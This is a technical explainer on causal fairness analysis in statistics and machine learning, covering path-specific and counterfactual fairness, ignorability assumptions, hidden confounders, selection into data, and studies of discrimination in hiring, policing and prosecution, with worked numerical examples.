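# Latent confounders in causal fairness analysis: how they break ignorability, and what individual-level fairness can still be guaranteed

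## What causal fairness methods estimate and what they assume

Causal fairness analysis is the part of statistics and machine learning that studies whether a characteristic such as gender or race, called the sensitive attribute, influences a decision about a person, and through what chain of causes. The decision may come from an official or from a classifier, a program that learns from past cases how to sort new ones. Simpler fairness measures compare rates, such as the share of women hired and the share of men hired. But the same gap in rates can arise in several ways, and people would call only some of them discrimination.

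The textbook case is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university rejected women more often than men, but women applied more often to departments with low admission rates. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa, 2019) treats the influence of gender through choice of department as fair, at least from the college's perspective. It would be unfair for the college to treat men and women differently when they had the same qualifications and applied to the same department.

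Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as an effect of the sensitive attribute on the outcome along certain disallowed causal pathways. They find the same idea in a 1996 ruling by a US appeals court, which asked whether an employer would have acted the same way toward someone of another race or sex with "everything else" the same. Someone has to judge which pathways to disallow, because the data do not determine this. For example, a fitness test may be a reasonable way to screen construction workers but not accountants.

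### Hiring for a physically demanding job

*Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint* (Chikahara, Sakaue and colleagues, 2021) uses a hiring example. Each applicant has a gender $A$ (0 for a woman, 1 for a man), qualifications $Q$, a number of children $D$ and physical strength $M$. A classifier $h$ takes all four as inputs and outputs a prediction $Y$, which is 1 for "hire" and 0 for "reject".

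A causal graph shows which variables affect which, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Here gender ($A$) and qualifications each have arrows to $D$, $M$ and $Y$, and $D$ and $M$ each have an arrow to $Y$. Number of children ($D$) and strength ($M$) are therefore mediators, because gender affects them and they affect the decision ($Y$). Gender can affect the decision along three pathways, $A \to Y$, $A \to D \to Y$ and $A \to M \to Y$. Chikahara and colleagues count the pathway through $M$ as fair because the job needs strength. They count the direct pathway as unfair, as well as the pathway through $D$, since it is discriminatory to turn women away over the possibility that they will have children. The symbol $\pi$ denotes the set of these two unfair pathways.

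Deleting gender and number of children ($D$) from the classifier's inputs would close both paths. But it may also reduce accuracy a lot while improving fairness very little, if gender hardly affects $D$ and $D$ carries information about something useful, such as communication skills. This is why researchers want to measure the unfair influence itself.

Structural equations make the graph quantitative. Each one gives a variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything else about the person that matters:

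$$D = A + U_D\,Q, \qquad M = 3A + 0.5\,Q + U_M .$$

The numbers are invented (the equation for $D$ gives every man one child more than he would have had as a woman, which nobody should take for demography). Write $D(a)$ and $M(a)$ for the values a person would have if gender were set to $a$. The two potential outcomes that matter are then

$$Y_0 = h\big(0,\,Q,\,D(0),\,M(0)\big), \qquad Y_\pi = h\big(1,\,Q,\,D(1),\,M(0)\big).$$

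$Y_0$ is the decision with gender set to female throughout. $Y_\pi$ is the decision with gender switched to male along the unfair pathways only, so $A$ and $D$ change while strength stays at $M(0)$. The difference $Y_\pi - Y_0$ is the unfair effect for that person.

Suppose the classifier hires whenever $Q + M + 2A - D$ is at least 4, and take a woman with $Q=2$, $D=1$ and $M=2$. From her number of children, $1 = 2U_D$, so $U_D = 0.5$. From her strength, $2 = 1 + U_M$, so $U_M = 1$. With those noise terms held fixed, she would have had $D(1) = 2$ and $M(1) = 5$ as a man. Her actual score is $2+2+0-1 = 3$, so the classifier rejects her. If her gender is changed only along the unfair pathways, her score is $2+2+2-2 = 4$, and the classifier hires her. Her unfair effect is 1. The calculation leaves out the strength of 5 because the employer may legitimately reward any advantage she would have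 gained from it.

A path-specific effect generalises this to any graph. Every variable on the chosen pathways passes on the value it would take under $A=1$, and every other variable keeps its value under $A=0$. The effect is the resulting change in the outcome. If only the direct pathway is chosen, this is the natural direct effect.

The effect along some pathways cannot be computed from data, even on average and with every variable recorded. Suppose that having children also changed a person's strength, adding an arrow $D \to M$ to the graph, and that the analyst called $A \to D \to M \to Y$ fair and $A \to D \to Y$ unfair. Then $D$ would have to take the value $D(1)$ along one arrow and $D(0)$ along the other, for the same person at the same time. This would make $D$ a recanting witness, which is a variable $Z$ with a path from $A$ to $Z$ in $\pi$, a path from $Z$ to $Y$ in $\pi$, and another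 path from $Z$ to $Y$ that is in the graph but outside $\pi$. Methods that estimate path-specific effects assume that there is no such variable. The hiring graph has none, because the only arrow out of $D$ goes straight to $Y$.

### How much fairness to ask for

The weakest requirement is that the unfair effect vanish on average over everyone:

$$E[\,Y_\pi - Y_0\,] = 0 .$$

Nabi and Shpitser use this criterion. They fit a model while constraining the average effect to lie between two chosen limits, and they consider the case where the limits remove the effect entirely to be the most relevant in practice. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) still defines the unfair effect as the same kind of average.

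Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, give a definition that also covers groups of people with identical recorded features. Applied to the full record, it requires

$$E[\,Y_\pi - Y_0 \mid X = x\,] = 0 \quad \text{for every } x,$$

where $X$ is everything on file about the applicant, here $A$, $Q$, $D$ and $M$. The most demanding version asks for the same decision for each person with probability 1, that is $P(Y_\pi = Y_0) = 1$. Chikahara and colleagues aim at this one, by pushing down the probability of individual unfairness (PIU), $P(Y_\pi \neq Y_0)$. Person-by-person equality implies a zero effect in every group with identical features, and that in turn implies a zero average. Neither implication runs backwards, as four applicants are enough to show for the average:

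| Applicant | $Y_0$ | $Y_\pi$ | Unfair effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Omar | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Ines | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Paul | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average effect is zero because the classifier hires half the group under either setting. Yet for Ruth and Omar, the decision depends on gender through a path that everyone has agreed is unfair. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) notes that a constraint on the average even permits a system that discriminates strongly against half the population and strongly in favour of the other half.

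Grouping by identical features detects the unfair effects on Ruth and Omar because their records differ at least in gender. It would miss opposite unfair effects on two men with the same record, because the effects cancel within their group. This cannot happen among women if the classifier is deterministic. A woman's $Y_0$ is the decision she actually receives, so all women with the same record share it, and a zero average effect in their group means that $Y_\pi$ equals $Y_0$ for each of them. For men, the record determines neither outcome, since both depend on the unseen $M(0)$. The two individual-level criteria therefore differ less than they appear to, and mostly for people whose attribute is not the baseline.

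Counterfactual fairness, the best-known definition in this literature, belongs with the group criterion but covers every pathway. Kusner and colleagues call a predictor $\hat Y$ counterfactually fair if, for every record $x$, every actual value $a$ and every alternative value $a'$,

$$P(\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a} = y \mid X=x, A=a) = P(\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a'} = y \mid X=x, A=a) \quad \text{for all } y,$$

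where the arrow means "with the attribute set to", and $X$ here leaves out $A$. Wu and colleagues accordingly file it as the special case in which the analyst conditions on the full record and treats all pathways as unfair.

The hiring example shows how counterfactual fairness differs from path-specific fairness. A rule that hires whenever $Q + M \ge 5$ rejects the woman above, whose total is 4, and still rejects her after the switch along the unfair pathways. If she is set to male throughout, her strength rises to 5 and her total to 7, and she is hired. The rule is therefore fair by the path-specific standard but not counterfactually fair. A second rule deducts three points from men and hires whenever $Q + M - 3A \ge 4$. Under the equation for $M$, the deduction exactly offsets men's extra strength, so the rule is counterfactually fair for everybody, but along the direct pathway alone it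 is biased against men. Neither standard implies the other, and the choice between them depends on whether strength is a legitimate ground for the decision. Kusner and colleagues also describe a path-dependent variant of counterfactual fairness for situations like the one at Berkeley.

Counterfactual fairness, as Kusner and colleagues define it, holds constant only what the protected attribute does not cause. Attributes that gender affects, such as number of children and strength, must therefore change with it. Restatements often omit this. For example, *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes counterfactual fairness as the same decision with race or gender altered, provided that "all other attributes remain constant". Holding them all constant captures only the direct effect of race or gender.

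Kusner and colleagues also considered requiring the two predictions to be equal with probability 1, but decided against it. A predictor that added fresh random noise in each hypothetical setting would fail that test even if the two predictions had identical distributions, and they were unsure whether such noise should count as unfair. Requiring equal predictions is equivalent to requiring equal distributions when the predictor has no randomness of its own.

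### The ignorability conditions

Computing the woman's potential outcomes required two known equations. In practice nobody knows the equations, and the data contain $D(0)$ and $M(0)$ only for women and $D(1)$ and $M(1)$ only for men. An analyst can hope to recover only the probabilities $P(Y_0 = 1)$ and $P(Y_\pi = 1)$, whose difference is the average unfair effect, and even this requires assumptions. The basic one is consistency, which means that setting an attribute to the value a person already has leaves the decision they get unchanged.

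The others go by the name of ignorability. Chikahara and colleagues use a form due to Huber (2014), in *Identifying Causal Mechanisms (Primarily) Based on Inverse Probability Weighting*. Write $Y(a,d,m)$ for the decision if gender, number of children and strength were all set by hand. For all values of the variables, and with $\perp$ for "is independent of":

1. $\{Y(a,d,m),\, D(a'),\, M(a'')\} \perp A \mid Q=q$. Among people with the same qualifications, gender is as good as randomly assigned. Men and women do not differ systematically in how many children or how much strength they would have under either gender, or in the decision they would get at fixed settings.
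2. $Y(a',d,m) \perp D \mid A=a,\, Q=q$. Among people of one gender with the same qualifications, the number of children someone actually has carries no information about the decision that person would get at fixed settings.
3. $Y(a',d,m) \perp M \mid A=a,\, Q=q$. The same holds for the strength someone actually has.
4. $P(A=a \mid Q=q,\, D=d,\, M=m) > 0$. Every combination of qualifications, children and strength that occurs must occur among both women and men. This is positivity.

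The conditions on the mediators would be needed even if a researcher could assign the attribute at random. Huber points out that people would still sort themselves into values of the mediator, generally not at random, so the analysis has to control for whatever affects both the mediator and the outcome.

How strong conditions 2 and 3 are as assumptions depends on $Y$. They are strong if $Y$ is a recorded outcome, such as past managers' hiring decisions, because a manager may have reacted to something in the interview that is related to strength and that nobody wrote down. If $Y$ is the prediction of a classifier $h$ that uses only $A$, $Q$, $D$ and $M$, both conditions hold automatically, because $Y(a,d,m) = h(a,q,d,m)$ is the same for everyone with qualifications $q$.

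That case still requires an assumption that the list does not state. $Y_\pi$ combines $D(1)$ with $M(0)$, and to work out how often each combination occurs, the analyst needs the two to be independent given $Q$. This is a cross-world independence, since $D(1)$ and $M(0)$ belong to different hypothetical settings of gender. Chikahara develops the method further in a doctoral thesis, *Causal Inference for Scientific Discoveries and Fairness-Aware Machine Learning*, and traces cross-world assumptions to mutually independent noise terms. No experiment can test such an assumption directly, because $D(1)$ and $M(0)$ cannot both be observed for the same person.

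### From a counterfactual to a weighted average

Given these assumptions, a probability about a hypothetical world becomes a sum over quantities in the data. Let $c_\theta(a,q,d,m)$ be the probability that the classifier, with parameters $\theta$, hires someone with that record. Begin with $P(Y_\pi = 1)$ written out over the possible values of $Q$, $D(1)$ and $M(0)$. Because gender is as good as random given $Q$, the distribution of $D(1)$ among all applicants with qualifications $q$ is the distribution of $D$ among the men. Likewise $M(0)$ follows the distribution of $M$ among the women. Substituting both gives

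$$P(Y_\pi = 1) = \sum_q P(q) \sum_d P(d \mid A{=}1, q) \sum_m P(m \mid A{=}0, q, d)\; c_\theta(1,q,d,m).$$

At each level of qualifications, the formula takes the number of children from the men and strength from the women, sets the applicant's sex to male, and averages the classifier's predictions.

Bayes' rule then replaces the separate distributions for men and women with probabilities of being a man or a woman given the record, which are easier to fit. The result is an inverse-probability-weighted estimator. For $n$ applicants with records $x_i$,

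$$\hat p_0 = \frac1n \sum_{i:\,a_i=0} \frac{c_\theta(x_i)}{\hat P(A{=}0 \mid q_i)}, \qquad \hat p_\pi = \frac1n \sum_{i:\,a_i=1} \hat w_i\, c_\theta(x_i),$$

$$\hat w_i = \frac{\hat P(A{=}1 \mid q_i,d_i)\;\hat P(A{=}0 \mid q_i,d_i,m_i)}{\hat P(A{=}1 \mid q_i)\;\hat P(A{=}0 \mid q_i,d_i)\;\hat P(A{=}1 \mid q_i,d_i,m_i)} .$$

Here $\hat p_0$ estimates $P(Y_0=1)$ from the women and $\hat p_\pi$ estimates $P(Y_\pi=1)$ from the men. Chikahara and colleagues get these estimates by fitting a model, such as a neural network, to the training data beforehand.

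The weights adjust the sample of men so that their strength is distributed like the women's, as $M(0)$ requires. Suppose that half the applicants at some level of qualifications are men and that number of children does not help predict gender. A strong man then gets a weight of 0.5 if 80% of applicants with his record are men, and a man for whom that share is only 20% gets a weight of 8.

The weights also show why positivity matters. If only one applicant in a hundred with a given record is a man, his weight is 198, and a few unusual men can determine the whole estimate. If no applicant with that record is a man, the formula divides by zero. Chikahara notes in the thesis that the weights serve to make the averages correct, and that they become extreme where the record predicts gender almost perfectly. A large weight is therefore not a sign that the person suffers discrimination.

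### Why individual fairness stays out of reach

$P(Y_0=1)$ and $P(Y_\pi=1)$ are marginal probabilities, each concerning one potential outcome. Joint probabilities concern both outcomes for the same person, such as the chance of being rejected under $Y_0$ and hired under $Y_\pi$. Ignorability identifies the marginal probabilities but not the joint distribution.

In the table above, both marginals are one half, so the average effect is zero, but the share of people treated unfairly could be anything from none to everyone, depending on how the outcomes are paired. If the classifier hires the same two people under $Y_0$ and $Y_\pi$, gender makes no unfair difference to anyone. If it hires the other two under $Y_\pi$, gender makes an unfair difference to all four. More data would not help, because the analyst never observes both outcomes for the same person. In the hiring example, the analyst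 sees $Y_0$ for a woman but neither outcome for a man, since his actual decision depends on $M(1)$ and both potential outcomes require $M(0)$.

Even a perfect experiment may not show whether a predictor is counterfactually fair. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) gives an example with no confounding. A measurement $X$ equals $X_0$ in group 0 and $X_1$ in group 1, and these two potential values are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$. The predictor is $X$ standardised within each group, so both groups have the same distribution of scores. Suppose both means are 0 and both variances are 1. Someone in group 0 with a score of $x$ would then have had, as a member of group 1, a normally distributed score with mean $\rho x$ and variance $1-\rho^2$. The two scores are identical when $\rho = 1$, which makes the predictor counterfactually fair,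 and independent when $\rho = 0$. Observational or randomised trial data can identify everything in the model except $\rho$.

The criterion for groups with identical features also depends on the joint distribution of $D(0)$ and $D(1)$, even though it is only an average. Conditioning on a woman's full record means conditioning on her $D(0)$, so the analyst needs the distribution of $D(1)$ among women with that $D(0)$. The equation $D = A + U_D Q$ determines this distribution by making $D(1)$ equal to $D(0)+1$ for everyone, but other equations would fit the data equally well. Of the criteria above, ignorability alone is enough to identify only the zero average.

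A latent confounder, an unrecorded variable that causes two or more of the variables in the analysis, also prevents the marginals from being identified. Nabi and Shpitser's invented dataset, meant to show how comparisons of rates mislead, also illustrates this problem. The sensitive attribute is a prior conviction, and gender influences both convictions and hiring. Half the population are men. An employer hires 6% of men with a conviction and 20% of men without one, compared with 1% and 5% of women. Men make up 99% of the people with a conviction and 1% of those without.

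Without the gender column, an analyst sees that the employer hires 5.95% of people with a conviction and 5.15% of people without one, which looks like equal treatment or a slight preference for people with convictions. With the gender column, the analyst can average over men and women according to their shares of the population, and finds that the employer would hire 3.5% of people if everyone had a conviction and 12.5% if nobody did. Without that column, even ten million rows would only give more precise estimates of the 5.95% and 5.15% rates.

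The same thing happens to effects that run through a mediator. Chiappa shows that if a common cause of the mediator and outcome is recorded, the analyst conditions on it and averages over it, much as the hiring formula does with $Q$. If it is not recorded, the effect is not identified, meaning that the distribution of the recorded data and the assumptions together do not determine a single value for it. Different causal models then fit the data perfectly but imply different amounts of discrimination.

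The two obstacles are independent. The missing joint distribution affects every causal fairness analysis, however complete the records, and prevents conclusions about individuals but not about averages. Hidden confounding depends on what the data collectors left out. Where it occurs, the averages can't be identified either, so a method that reasons from the marginals to individuals no longer has reliable marginals to start from.

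Nabi and Shpitser conclude that when an effect is not identified, the discrimination cannot be removed without further assumptions, and that ad hoc repairs reflect a misunderstanding of the problem. In a domain such as predicting reoffending, they would rather have a method fail openly now than apply an improper correction that preserves the discrimination. In the same situation, Wu and colleagues compute the range of effects that the data allow.

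## Finding which estimates a hidden common cause would break

No dataset records everything, so an analyst has to work out which omissions would matter for a particular estimate. The first step is to list the attribute, the mediators and the outcome. For each pair of these, the analyst asks whether any unrecorded variable could influence both. If one could, the analyst adds it to the causal graph as a node $H$ with an arrow to each of the two, and checks which ignorability condition it breaks.

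In the hiring graph the last step is almost mechanical. Each structural equation has its own noise term, and adding $H$ puts the same hidden quantity into two of them. With qualifications held fixed, every ignorability condition amounts to a claim that certain noise terms are unrelated:

- Condition 1 compares the noise in gender with the noise in number of children ($D$), strength ($M$) and the outcome.
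- Condition 2 compares the outcome with $D$.
- Condition 3 compares the outcome with $M$.
- The unlisted cross-world assumption compares $D$ with $M$.

Four variables make six pairs, and each pair appears in exactly one of these places.

The list of pairs also depends on which outcome the analyst is auditing. A recorded outcome $Y$ may reflect a manager's reaction to $H$, but a classifier's prediction $\hat Y$ depends only on its recorded inputs. No arrow can run from $H$ to $\hat Y$, so an analyst auditing predictions can remove every pair that includes the outcome.

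| Hidden cause shared by | What fails | Lost when auditing recorded outcomes | Lost when auditing predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and outcome | Condition 1 | Direct and total effects | Nothing |
| Gender and a mediator | Condition 1 | Total effect and effects through that mediator | The same |
| Two mediators | Cross-world independence | Effects that combine $D(1)$ with $M(0)$ | The same |
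| A mediator and outcome | Condition 2 or 3 | Direct effect and the effect through that mediator | Nothing |

Chikahara and colleagues also distinguish a causal model of the prediction from one of the recorded outcome. But they warn that the conditions fail whenever some recorded variables share a hidden cause. This warning is too broad for predictions, whose estimates remain valid when strength and past hiring share a hidden cause.

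### Going through the pairs

**Attribute and outcome.** *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022) gives a hiring example where the sensitive attribute is political belief. Richer candidates tend to be more conservative and to attend better universities, so an employer who ignores politics will still hire more conservatives. *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) uses the example of prison sentences, with race as the attribute. The data include the offence and criminal history but often lack the defendant's housing situation, family background and birthplace.

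With such a gap, the outcomes of one group no longer show what the other group would have received in its place, and the analyst loses the total and direct effects. One kind of effect survives. Leaving $Q$ and $D$ aside, the effect through strength among women is

$$\sum_m P(Y{=}1 \mid A{=}0, m)\,\big[P(m \mid A{=}1) - P(m \mid A{=}0)\big],$$

which uses only women's outcomes and so never compares them with men's.

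**Attribute and mediator.** *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) studies encounters between police and civilians. The attribute is the civilian's race, the mediator is whether officers stop the civilian, and the outcome is whether officers use force. If police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily and the analyst does not adjust for neighbourhood, neighbourhood is a hidden cause of both race and stops.

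In the hiring example, this kind of confounding means that an analyst can no longer use men's records to infer how many children or how much strength the women would have had as men. This affects both audits. An analyst auditing a classifier knows $h$ exactly but doesn't know which values to use as its inputs.

Which estimates fail depends on which mediator the hidden cause affects. If it links gender to strength, the analyst can still estimate the average unfair effect among women, because $Y_\pi$ uses $M(0)$, which is observed for every woman. If it links gender to number of children, the analyst can no longer estimate that average, because $Y_\pi$ also depends on $D(1)$. Auditing only the direct pathway for a woman requires no ignorability assumption, because the analyst just changes the gender on her record and runs the classifier again.

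**Two mediators.** This case is easy to miss because all four of the conditions Huber lists can hold. Suppose an unrecorded health condition affects strength and whether someone has children in women, but neither in men. Half the applicants don't have it. If they were women, each would have an 80% chance of being strong and, independently, an 80% chance of having children. For the other half, both chances would be 20%. If all the applicants were men, half would have children. The classifier hires a man only if he is strong and childless.

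$P(\hat Y_\pi = 1)$ combines $D(1)$ with $M(0)$. Half the applicants would be childless as men, half would be strong as women, and the two are unrelated, so the answer is 25%. The usual formula takes strength from women with the same number of children. Only 32% of childless women are strong, so it gives $0.5 \times 0.32$, or 16%. That would be correct if every applicant would have the same number of children under either gender, and the data would look identical. The hidden common cause does not break estimates of effects that keep the two mediators together, such as the total effect, which uses $D(1)$ with $M(1)$.

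**Mediator and outcome.** In policing, an officer's suspicion or sense of threat can lead to both a stop and the use of force. Knox and colleagues consider such a variable almost certain to exist. Schröder and colleagues sort hidden confounding into attribute–outcome, attribute–mediator and attribute–covariate types, so users of their framework must handle mediator–outcome confounding separately.

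When the outcome is a recorded decision, the analyst can no longer separate the direct effect of gender from its effect through the mediator. The analyst can still estimate the total effect, because gender shares no hidden cause with any other variable. If the hidden cause links strength to past hiring, the analyst can also estimate the effect through number of children alone, since that calculation can leave out strength.

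The first of two remaining complications concerns qualifications. A hidden cause that links qualifications to gender does no harm by itself, because the analyst compares men and women with equal qualifications. A hidden cause that links qualifications to strength is also harmless by itself. But if both exist, holding qualifications fixed creates an association between gender and strength, because equally qualified applicants who lacked one advantage are more likely to have had the other.

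The second is that gender may affect $H$. If women have had fewer chances to gain experience, experience is an unrecorded mediator. Recording it may not be enough, because experience could influence hiring both directly and through strength. If an analyst called only the direct route unfair, experience would be a recanting witness.

### A worked example with hidden experience

Suppose the applicants have equal qualifications and number of children plays no role. Experience of physical work, $H$, is missing from the file. Half the women and half the men have it, and it makes people stronger:

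| Share who are strong | Without experience | With experience |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 20% | 80% |
| Men | 60% | 90% |

Managers learn about experience at the interview and hire exactly the applicants who have it, so they hire half the women and half the men. Neither gender nor strength affects their decisions, so the true direct effect of gender is zero.

The analyst sees only gender, strength and the decisions. Among strong applicants, 80% of the women have experience but only 60% of the men, because men are often strong without it. Among the rest, 20% of each gender have it. These are also the hiring rates. The formula for the direct effect averages the gap between men and women over the women's distribution of strength, and half the women are strong:

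$$0.5\,(0.6-0.8) + 0.5\,(0.2-0.2) = -0.10 .$$

The analyst would conclude that the employer penalises men by ten percentage points. The formula also gives an effect of plus ten points through strength (with gender set to male), although strength has no effect on anyone's chances. The two errors cancel, so the formula correctly gives a total effect of zero.

Now take an employer who does favour men, and who hires with probability $0.8H + 0.08A$. Every man gets a bonus of eight points. The hiring rates are 64% for strong women, 56% for strong men, 16% for other women and 24% for other men, so the formula gives

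$$0.5\,(0.56-0.64) + 0.5\,(0.24-0.16) = 0 .$$

Overall, this employer hires 48% of men and 40% of women. The formula attributes the entire gap to strength. If the auditor accepts strength as a legitimate ground for hiring, the employer passes.

Suppose a classifier is trained on the first employer's records, with gender and strength as inputs, and hires with the probabilities found there. Changing a strong woman's record to male lowers her chance of being hired from 80% to 60%. Averaged over all women, the direct effect is minus ten points, a figure that was wrong for the managers but is correct for the classifier. The classifier discriminates even though the managers did not, because it uses strength as a stand-in for experience, and strength is weaker evidence of experience in men than in women.

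The estimated average direct effect for a classifier trained on the second employer's records is zero, which is also correct. This average combines a loss of eight points for strong women with a gain of eight for the others, so the classifier meets the average criterion but fails the individual one.

### Whether race or sex can have a hidden common cause

Three of the six pairs involve the attribute, and many fairness papers assume that these three have no hidden common cause. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, call this assumption ancestral closure, and it also excludes any recorded cause of the attribute. They find it in most of the causal graphs in the literature and think it makes sense in many cases, since nothing could be said to cause someone's gender, or many disabilities.

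It is plainly false for attributes such as political belief or a prior conviction. Race is a problem because children inherit it from their parents along with much else. Fawkes and colleagues point out that in the United States and many other Western countries, the race a child is born to is correlated with the family's education, socioeconomic status and neighbourhood. These can affect almost any outcome later in life. Birthplace, from the sentencing example, works the same way. Condition 1 fails whenever race is associated with such factors and they affect a mediator or the outcome, even if they don't strictly cause race.

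Kusner and colleagues suggested treating the parents' race as a sensitive attribute too. Otherwise a decision-maker could discriminate based on the mother's race and still satisfy the definition. But the parents' race has the same correlates one generation earlier. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* by Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) also argues that birth is not the ultimate starting point for the effects of race.

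Whether to adjust for family wealth also depends partly on what race is. The most common view in the social sciences is that historical differences in resources are part of what makes racial categories real, so adjusting for them would remove some of the effect under study. Fawkes and colleagues leave race out of their formal analysis for this reason.

Knox and colleagues study encounters instead of people, which avoids the question of what causes a person's race. They imagine putting someone of another race into the same encounter, with the place, the time and any criminal activity unchanged. It then matters why police encounter people of different races in different circumstances, and there are many causes, such as where police patrol.

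The objection is strongest for sex, because sex at birth is close to random. But a dataset of law school applicants or borrowers includes only some of the people who were born.

### Selection into the data

When the attribute and another variable both affect who is included in the data, the two become associated among the people included. This distorts an estimate much as a hidden common cause would. Binkyte and colleagues describe hiring data that come mostly from trade union records. Liberals join unions more often, and so do people who have been hired. A conservative in these records is therefore likely to be there because they were hired, so employers appear to prefer conservatives even if they have no preference.

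Fawkes and colleagues analyse the problem for sex, which they generously assume is as good as randomly assigned in the general population. They let $S=1$ mark the people in the dataset. Among law school applicants, ignorability would mean that the male applicants, had they been born female, would all have gone to college, taken the admission test and applied, with the same spread of grades as the actual female applicants. In the 1950s, when women had poor access to higher education, most of those men would probably not have gone to college if they had been born female.

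The error can also hurt the people a fairness method is meant to protect. For example, a disability might halve the hours someone can study. An applicant who gets through college and applies to law school despite it is probably exceptional, and would have done extremely well without it. A model that assumes ignorability predicts that, without the disability, this person would have earned the same grades as an average applicant who doesn't have it.

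Most causal fairness methods use models with independent noise terms and an attribute that shares no causes. Fawkes and colleagues prove that such a model can reproduce the true counterfactuals only if ignorability holds within the selected sample, $X(a) \perp A \mid S=1$, where $X$ stands for the recorded features. They give three situations in which it would:

- The data cover the whole population, as a census does.
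- Selection is unrelated to the attribute and the features, as in a random sample.
- Selection depends on them, but its effects happen to cancel exactly.

They see no clear way to argue for exact cancellation in fairness problems. Law school applicants are neither a census nor a random sample.

In some datasets it is possible to prove the failure. Take women with recorded features $x$. Let $p_f(x)$ be their chance of entering the data and $p_m(x)$ the chance they would have had as men, and let $\bar p_f$ and $\bar p_m$ be the shares of all women and of all men who enter. Fawkes and colleagues show that ignorability in the sample requires, for every $x$,

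$$\frac{p_f(x)}{\bar p_f} = \frac{p_m(x)}{\bar p_m} ,$$

and the same with the sexes exchanged. In words, a woman's chance of entering the data, relative to the average woman's, has to equal the chance she would have had as a man, relative to the average man's. Since $p_m(x)$ cannot exceed 1, no type of woman can have a chance of inclusion above $\bar p_f / \bar p_m$.

Adult, a standard fairness dataset drawn from US census records, breaks this limit. Women make up 33% of the dataset and 50.9% of the population, so the limit is 0.475. But the dataset includes every person in the census database who passes fixed filters, such as working more than zero hours and earning more than $100, so a woman who passes them is certain to be included.

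The limit is 0.789 for the law school data (the paper's main table lists 0.753, but its own figures give the higher number) and 0.421 for the German Credit data. To reject ignorability there, someone would have to find a type of woman whose chance of inclusion exceeds the limit, which is harder when people choose whether to apply. A dataset that passes the test may still violate ignorability.

Huber's first condition is weaker than the one this test rejects, because it compares men and women only when they have the same covariates. Adjusting for age would correct for selection that depended only on sex and age. But it is not enough for Adult, where the filters act on hours and earnings, which sex affects. Fawkes and colleagues conclude that the experiments on Adult by Chiappa and by Nabi and Shpitser do not meet the conditions that would guarantee identification. The test does not measure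 how large the resulting errors are. Because this kind of selection ties gender to the features, it undermines audits of both predictions and past decisions.

One possible solution is to study only people who would have entered the data under either sex, but nobody can identify them. Another is to imagine changing a person's sex at the moment of application. The analyst would then change only the recorded sex, leaving college grades and test scores as they are because they came earlier. The resulting question is coherent but much narrower.

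### The dispute over police records

Researchers who study police violence face the same choice, because their data usually cover only people officers stopped. Knox and colleagues argue that if race influences stops, the usual comparison of the force used against stopped minority and white civilians is biased, even when race is as good as random given the recorded circumstances.

They divide encounters by whom officers would have stopped. In an "always-stop" encounter, such as a violent crime in progress, officers would stop a civilian of any race. In a "racial stop", they would stop a minority civilian but not a white one. The records therefore include white civilians only from always-stop encounters, but minority civilians from both kinds. In an extreme case, officers stop white people only for serious crimes and minority civilians whatever they are doing. Stopped white civilians would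 then pose more of a threat on average and might face more force, which would look like bias against white people.

Knox and colleagues reanalysed data that the economist Roland Fryer had studied, covering about five million pedestrian stops in New York from 2003 to 2013. The records contain 779,894 uses of force against Black and Hispanic civilians. The usual comparison, with controls for circumstances, implies that about 10% of these would not have happened had the civilians been white. After correcting for racial bias in who was stopped, Knox and colleagues estimate the share at 39%.

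A short calculation shows where the difference comes from. If 10% of the force was discriminatory, the other 90% is what officers would have used at the rate for stopped white civilians. Knox and colleagues calculate from earlier work by Gelman, Fagan and Kiss that 32% of stops of Black civilians were racial stops, meaning that officers would not have stopped those civilians, or used force on them, had they been white. If that share applies to both groups, only $0.68 \times 0.90$, or 61%, of the force would have happened anyway.

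The corrected figure therefore depends heavily on the 32%. A second study, which compared how often stops turned up evidence of a crime, implies at least 34%. The correction also assumes that officers never stop a white civilian they would have let pass if that person had been a minority, and that force is at least as likely in always-stop encounters as in racial stops. It still needs race to be ignorable given the recorded circumstances, which Knox and colleagues assume without defending. A later *Corrigendum* concerns the shares used to calculate the article's bounds per thousand encounters.

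They suggest that the problem extends well beyond policing. Gaebler and colleagues disagree, and their counterexample is a prosecutor who decides whether to charge people whom the police have arrested. Here two officials each form an impression of the person's race. The arrest comes after the police officer's impression but before the prosecutor's. An analyst can therefore ask how the prosecutor would have treated the same arrested person if the file had given a different race. Gaebler and colleagues call the condition for answering this subset ignorability:

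$$Y(z) \perp Z \mid X,\, M=1 ,$$

where $Z$ is race as the prosecutor perceives it, $Y(z)$ is the charging decision if the prosecutor perceived race $z$, $X$ is the other information about the case, and $M=1$ means that police made an arrest. Among arrested people with the same recorded case, perceived race must carry no information about how the prosecutor would respond to either race. It does not matter why the police made the arrest, or whether they discriminated.

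The condition is plausible for the same reason that audits of classifiers avoid some kinds of confounding. A prosecutor who works only from the file can't react to anything outside it. So if the analyst has the whole file, anything else that led to the arrest can affect the charging decision only through information the analyst already has.

Gaebler and colleagues checked this by simulation. They tested 25 combinations of levels of police and prosecutor discrimination, generating 10,000 datasets of 100,000 people for each. When the analyst had the officer's written report, the estimates of discrimination were accurate however biased the arrests were, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 94% to 96% of the time. Without the report, the estimates were too low in every combination, and the intervals contained the true value only 1% to 30% of the time.

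They then studied felony arrests from 2013 to 2019 in a large US county, using 25,918 cases to analyse race and 34,871 to analyse gender. After adjusting for criminal history, alleged offences, location and other details, they estimated that being perceived as Black lowered the chance of a charge by 0.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a decrease of 1.8 to an increase of 0.2. They estimated that being perceived as male raised the chance by 2.5 points, with an interval from 1.4 to 3.7.

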